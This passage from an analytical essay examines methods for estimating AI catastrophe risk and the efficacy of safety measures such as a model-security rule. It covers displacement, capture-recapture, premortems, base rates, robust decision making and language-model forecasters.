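A large experiment in Bogotá gave a less encouraging result. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Crime appeared to move to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a total reduction of more than 2%. Property crime moved most easily. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggested that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion.

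If that is right, displacement could be a serious problem for the security rule. People who want to steal an AI model are likely to have a lasting motive, such as money or military power, and may have several ways to get what they want. Most of the crime studies looked only at nearby areas, so we can learn little from them about a determined group that can choose targets anywhere in the world. Assuming that half of the blocked probability moves is a guess, but the evidence does not justify assuming that none of it does.

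The damage also depends on what attackers do after they are blocked. In the table, every attack that moves to another route succeeds. Suppose instead that after half of the blocked thefts, which account for 1.6 points, the thieves try to misuse a model as paying customers. The rule stops half of those attempts too, so 0.8 points get through and the rule removes 4.1 points in total. If the thieves could download an equally dangerous model instead, all 1.6 points would get through and the rule would remove 3.3.

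### Several errors at once

These errors can compound. The next table starts with the analyst's estimate and corrects it step by step. It uses the same invented amounts as before and halves the efficacy on every pathway, including the unlisted ones.

| Correction | Total risk | Points removed | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.9 | 49% |
| Add the unlisted pathways | 20% | 5.9 | 29.5% |
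| Also halve every efficacy | 20% | 2.95 | 14.8% |
| Also let half of the blocked probability move | 20% | 1.5 | 7.4% |

The analyst's estimate of the relative reduction was nearly seven times too high, but her estimate of the absolute reduction was only a little over three times too high, because she also underestimated the total risk by half, which partly offset her other errors. If she had overestimated the total risk, her absolute estimate would have been further off than her relative one.

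The missing pathways can also change which measure looks better if one is much narrower than the other. For example, an emergency power to halt AI development with an efficacy of 30% on every pathway, listed or not, would remove 3 points on the analyst's list, while the security rule would remove 4.9. With the unlisted pathways included, the power would remove 6 points and the rule 5.9.

Displacement widens the gap. If half of the blocked probability moves to unlisted pathways, where each measure has another chance to block it, the emergency power removes 3.9 points and the security rule removes 3.2.

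## Which changes to the method make the estimates better?

Fixing one of these errors usually leaves the others in place. For example, listing more pathways does not make the efficacy estimates less optimistic, and a better estimate of the total risk does not change the estimated share of it that a measure removes. Researchers have tested some remedies on problems with known answers, but others have good arguments for them and have almost never been tested.

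### Comparing separate lists

The easiest way to find more pathways is to have several people write lists separately and then combine them. In the Oklahoma experiments on students' majors, this worked better than a group discussion, but the combined lists still had large gaps.

Separate lists also give a clue to the size of the gap. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch carry marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish. The simplest formula for this method, capture-recapture, uses the sizes of the two catches, n₁ and n₂, and the number of fish in both, m:

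Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one analyst lists 20 pathways, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first analyst found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds, so a reasonable guess is that her 20 are two thirds of all the pathways, which would make 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different pathways, which would leave five that neither analyst found.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. A newer formula gives about 32 pathways, with a standard error of 5. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (Berenberg and Bagrow, 2018) applied this formula to lists of causes. It compared three large collections of statements, such as "virus causes sickness", that members of the public had contributed. From the small overlap, it estimated that the collections held only about 6% of some 293,000 causes and effects that people could name.

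Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspectors have missed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the formula on documents whose defects were already known, such as a 17-page cash machine specification containing 29 defects. Professionals at NASA inspected the documents individually. Most of the estimates were too low. With three inspectors, even the best version was typically off by more than 27%, and the researchers advise against using any version with fewer than four. With four or five inspectors, the typical error fell to between 5% and 16% for versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

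That is a good result for such a simple method, but it comes from documents with a few dozen defects each. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the research evaluated the method, and called for more experience in applying it.

The estimates come out too low because people tend to miss the same things. Suppose there are 60 pathways, of which 30 occur to people fairly easily and 30 occur to nobody. If one analyst lists 20 of the easy ones and another lists 15, about 10 will be on both lists. The formula again gives 30, which is half the true number. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tried to correct the underestimate with a factor based on past experience. An analyst of AI catastrophes has no such experience, but she can at least recruit people who are likely to have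 different blind spots, such as a burglar and a naval officer instead of two AI researchers who have read the same books.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one analyst covers cyberattacks and another covers biology, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of missing pathways. The same happens if they describe one pathway in different words and nobody notices. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares such errors to the "ghost" animals that biologists create when they misread a genetic sample. A ghost appears in only one sample, so it adds to the count without adding to the overlap. The paper counted links between parts of a very long computer-checked proof, and a text search that was right 82% of the time led to an estimate 22% too high.

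The two hospital teams analysed the same antibiotics, but only 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both lists. If the lists were equally long, the formula implies that the teams together found about half of all the failures. That figure could easily be wrong, because there were only two teams and there is some uncertainty about wording, but it is a reason to doubt that either list is complete.

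Capture-recapture also counts pathways without showing how probable they are. Five missing pathways might account for 0.1 or 10 percentage points of risk. A related method, the Good-Turing estimate, gives a probability directly, but it requires real events. If a company tests an AI system in 1,000 sessions and 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once, the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

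*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this probability that is meant to hold throughout a test. In a trial where the researchers knew the true probability, the limit held through 3,000 sessions 97.3% of the time, against a target of 95%. The limit could help a company decide when it has tested enough for ordinary failures, but it cannot provide an estimate for the residual category for catastrophes, because nobody has a sample of catastrophes to count.

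### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and each member writes down reasons before anyone discusses them. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in his 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. The article cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

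Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The extra reasons would still be useful to someone with a short list, but they might all be variations on the reasons she already had.

A later trial, described in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, did examine quality, using a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo as its test case. Collins reports that 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six and had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and more of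 the serious risks that planners had overlooked in the real project behind the case.

This is the best evidence that premortems find missing pathways, because the researchers could compare the teams' answers with what actually happened. But the 101 participants made up only about 20 teams, and a study of one torpedo provides limited support for conclusions about other plans.

Most other trials measured confidence. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for locking down a university during a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, or listing only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, the premortem group's confidence also rose the most. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar fall among 53 students who considered a plan for dealing with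 a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in groups rather than alone made no clear difference.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. They probably are when they estimate the efficacy of a measure they designed themselves, but no trial has shown that estimates are closer to the truth after a premortem. An analyst who lowers an efficacy estimate from 80% to 60% has probably moved it in the right direction, but the size of the change is arbitrary. If a reviewer asks her for a long list of failures and she runs out of ideas, she may even become more confident, as did the students who had to find ten alternatives.

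Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found another drawback of premortems in four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. They also led people to blame their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather, and didn't get them to do more to improve their results. The designer of a security rule might imagine that it failed because of a reckless government and overlook a loophole in her own draft. A premortem by people who did not write the rule would avoid some of this.

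### Judging the whole before the parts

An analyst can keep a long list from inflating the total by estimating the total before she writes the list. She starts from a base rate, adjusts it for what is different about the present case, and writes the figure down. She then divides that figure among the pathways, so adding or splitting a pathway changes the shares but not the total.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives an example of the first step. It counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. For events that killed at least 10%, it estimates a rate of 0.2% per year, or about 5% over 25 years. All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. Because no new technology had directly caused such a catastrophe, the essay argues that novelty alone is no reason to estimate a risk far above the base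 rate. It argues that features AI shares with past causes, such as the ability to copy itself and adapt, are a reason for concern.

The estimate depends heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. At 2% per year, the chance of at least one over 25 years is about 40%, eight times the figure for the deadlier kind. According to the essay, historians may have recorded fewer of the early events, and the decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm. With a base rate, an analyst can't reach 40% just by imagining five plausible scenarios, but she still has to decide which class of past events AI belongs to.

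The evidence for starting with past cases comes from ordinary forecasting questions. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who said they had started with past cases were more accurate. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms, which had a financial incentive to be accurate, and found that helping firms use data better modestly improved their forecasts. The forecasts of AI progress show the weakness of this approach, because the past was a poor guide once progress had sped up.

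Fixing the total does not improve the estimate of relative risk reduction, which depends only on the shares and the efficacies. If the analyst's list contains a pathway she had forgotten, she should raise the total. A sensible rule would let her do so only if she can name something her first estimate left out.

The shares still depend on how she divides the possibilities, so she could divide them in several ways and average the answers. She could sort catastrophes by who causes them, then by what technology they involve, then by how soon they happen. In the earlier example, giving every category the same probability led to an estimated relative risk reduction of 35% with four categories and 50% with six. The average, 42.5%, depends less on either choice of categories. It is further from the true figure of 49% than the 50% estimate, but an analyst who doesn't know the true figure can't tell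 which list to trust. The 15-point gap between the two estimates also shows how much the categories matter.

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge tested a way to stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. They divided all the possible values into intervals and asked people for the probability of each one, instead of asking for a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. In three experiments, the ranges they calculated from these probabilities contained the true value much more often than the ranges people gave directly. People who had used the method also gave better ranges when later asked for one directly.

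Suppose an expert estimates how many AI models criminals will steal in the next five years.

| Number of thefts | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1–2 | 30% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 12% |
| More than 10 | 8% |

A range that starts at zero must extend to 10 to cover at least 90% of her probability. If asked directly for a range, she might have said 0 to 4, because she would not have considered the higher numbers. The method widens a range but does not correct its centre. Partition dependence may explain some of the improvement, since the pull towards equal probabilities puts more weight on the extremes. However, the researchers found that the benefit persisted when the number and width of the intervals changed.

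Probability training helps reduce overconfidence, as forecasting tournaments showed. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials.

### Separating the pathways from the measure

The person who proposes a measure tends to list the pathways it blocks. A simple precaution is to have other people write the pathways and estimate their probabilities before they learn what the measure is. A second group then judges how well the measure would work against each pathway. Doctors in medical trials often assess patients without knowing who received the drug, for much the same reason.

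Nobody seems to have tested separating the groups on safety measures, so the case for it rests on the algebra of the combined errors. If the first group doesn't know about the security rule, it has no particular reason to overrate theft, so its errors should be less correlated with the rule's efficacies. The groups could still share an error, because AI specialists all know the popular proposals and years of discussion may have made model theft vivid to everyone. Separating the groups also doesn't correct overly optimistic efficacy estimates.

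Optimism is easier to correct when some of the predictions can be tested soon. Before the government adopts the security rule, it could hire professional hackers to try to steal a harmless dummy model from companies that already follow the rule. Suppose forecasters expect the rule to stop 80% of attempts and it stops 40%. Using 40% for theft lowers the estimate of the rule's total effect from 4.9 points to 3.3 and the relative reduction from 49% to 33%. If forecasters predicted twice the actual efficacy in several such tests, that would also be a reason to halve their estimates of the efficacies that nobody can test.

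The trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory was a proxy of this kind, and forecasters can get more practice in simulated worlds. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated people who forecast many studies was more accurate than other forecasters, which suggests using the same panel for every test. But a hired hacker with a three-month contract is a poor proxy for a state with ten years, and a company may prepare for the test in ways that don't help against a real attack. A proxy can therefore give stronger evidence that an efficacy estimate is too high than that it is right.

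### Finding questions that would change people's minds

Analysts still have to choose which near-term questions to ask. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find them. They asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which events would change that estimate a lot. From the answers they wrote 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how their estimates of extinction risk would change depending on whether each one happened.

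The researchers ranked the questions by their "value of information", which depends on how much a person expects the answer to change her mind. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10%. She gives some event a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate to 26% if it happened and lower it to 6% if it didn't. Those answers are consistent, because 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% is 10%. Another event might raise her estimate to 90%, but if she gives it only a one in a thousand chance, asking about it will probably teach her very little.

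McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones, and those about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether AI systems would do something by 2030 such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

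These scores measure how much eight people thought they would learn. They do not show that the answers would make anyone's estimate more accurate, or even that the forecasters would change their minds as they predicted. The 2025 biosecurity survey gives some reason for doubt. Its experts said how high they would put the risk if models matched a team of virologists, but once models had done so, a different group of forecasters put the risk much lower.

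The institute has continued to ask such questions, including in its forecasts of the laboratory trial, and now also regularly surveys AI specialists, economists and superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030, when their own questions begin to resolve, whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Even after that check, the answers will be conditional forecasts, which don't show whether preventing an event would lower the risk.

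### Testing a plan without probabilities

Robust decision making avoids much of this trouble by not estimating how likely each future is. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts build a computer model of how a plan works and choose a standard the plan must meet. They run the model for hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. A statistical program then looks for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan falls short, and the analysts revise the plan and test it again.

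A water agency near Los Angeles used the method to examine its long-term plan. The plan tended to fail when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could look for ways to cope with that combination, and watch for signs of it, without first agreeing on how likely it was.

We can apply a very small version of the same test to the security rule. Suppose the government wants the rule to remove at least 20% of the risk and considers the three errors from the earlier example: unlisted pathways add 10 points, every efficacy is half its estimate, or half of the blocked probability moves elsewhere.

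| What goes wrong | Relative risk reduction | Meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | Yes |
| Unlisted pathways | 29.5% | Yes |
| Lower efficacies | 24.5% | Yes |
| Displacement | 24.5% | Yes |
| Unlisted pathways and lower efficacies | 14.8% | No |
| Unlisted pathways and displacement | 14.8% | No |
| Lower efficacies and displacement | 12.3% | No |
| All three | 7.4% | No |

The case for the rule holds if any one of the errors is present, but not if two or more are. This result is more useful to an official than a single figure of 49%, because it shows that she should try to rule out at least two of the errors before relying on the rule. She might start with the efficacy estimates, since hired hackers can test them.

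The rule fails in four of the eight futures, but this does not mean it has a 50% chance of failing, because the count depends on which futures the analyst chose to include. Adding five mild ones would make the rule look safer. A government choosing between this rule and one that fails under different conditions will also need some idea of which conditions are more likely.

Robust decision making uses a computer to generate thousands of futures, but only by varying what someone put in the model. A model without a pathway for state secrecy will never produce a future in which state secrecy matters. The method therefore handles uncertain numbers well but does little about missing scenarios, except let the analyst see what would happen if those scenarios were large.

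### Language models as list-makers and forecasters

A language model can write a hundred pathways in a minute, without fatigue or the pressure to agree with a boss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses models for a hazard analysis in which a program goes through every control action in a system to identify how it could be unsafe. In one run, a model analysing the method's own software identified 15 hazards and linked all 156 unsafe actions to at least one of them. The model completed every entry the program required, but a hazard that didn't fit any of those entries would still be missing.

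Repeated runs were also fairly consistent. Across models from four companies and three hardware systems, the number of unsafe actions a model found usually varied by no more than 12% between runs, and one model gave the same results every time. Consistency makes the work easier to check, but it is a problem for capture-recapture. Two identical lists overlap completely, so the formula would put the number of missing pathways at zero. Models from different companies may also miss many of the same pathways, because they learned from much of the same text. Their lists are more useful as a supplement to lists from people with varied backgrounds than as a replacement.

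AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters. In early 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on the test by 2028, but several systems had already matched them by July.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but some of its objections matter here. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, so comparing the scores requires a statistical adjustment. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial markets, which have plenty of data. There is far less data on unprecedented catastrophes, so a system's rank on the test gives little reason to trust its estimates of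 them.

Researchers can check some of a model's forecasts without waiting for events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues asked models logically related questions and measured how much money a trader could make from the contradictions. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents and pay out a dollar on at most one, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

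The same test would quickly show whether a model's probabilities for three kinds of theft add up to more than its probability for theft overall. People could take the test too. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a model that answers 50% to every question and to its opposite is consistent on each pair, but its answers are uninformative.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, a study of why some AI forecasters do better than others, bears more directly on scenario lists. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tested AI agents on more than 1,300 questions about events in late 2025, giving them only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. The best agent running on a single model had a Brier score of 0.130, where lower is better. Averaging four runs from three different models lowered the score to 0.125, and a more elaborate system scored 0.119.

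The researchers then had another model rank ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent they were in each written explanation. Asking why the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three habits in 38% of the better system's explanations, compared with 4% to 10% for the single-model agents. Considering other points of view and unlikely events was also more prominent in the better system's explanations.

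This is consistent with the idea that looking for blind spots improves a forecast, but it doesn't show that it does. The better system had other advantages, and its developers say that averaging, correcting for known biases and forecasting related questions improve accuracy. Its explanations also followed a set structure that the others lacked, which may have made some habits easier to see. A fair test would add the search for blind spots to one agent, change nothing else, and compare the scores.

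One question was whether Nigerian university lecturers would hold a strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. Their union had announced an ultimatum, then a two-week warning strike, then an indefinite one, and the warning strike had just begun. The single-model agent extrapolated this sequence to an indefinite strike and put the probability of a strike at 72%. The better system put it at 30%, taking into account that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands and that the union usually gave the government some weeks after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended its action after nine days and signed an agreement in December.

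Human experts who reviewed the single-model agent's worst forecasts found that it often misjudged leaders' incentives and whether leaders would do what they had announced. Estimates of a safety rule's efficacy depend heavily on these judgments, since a government can announce a rule and never enforce it. The experts also found that the agent sometimes kept using a base rate after the conditions behind it had changed.
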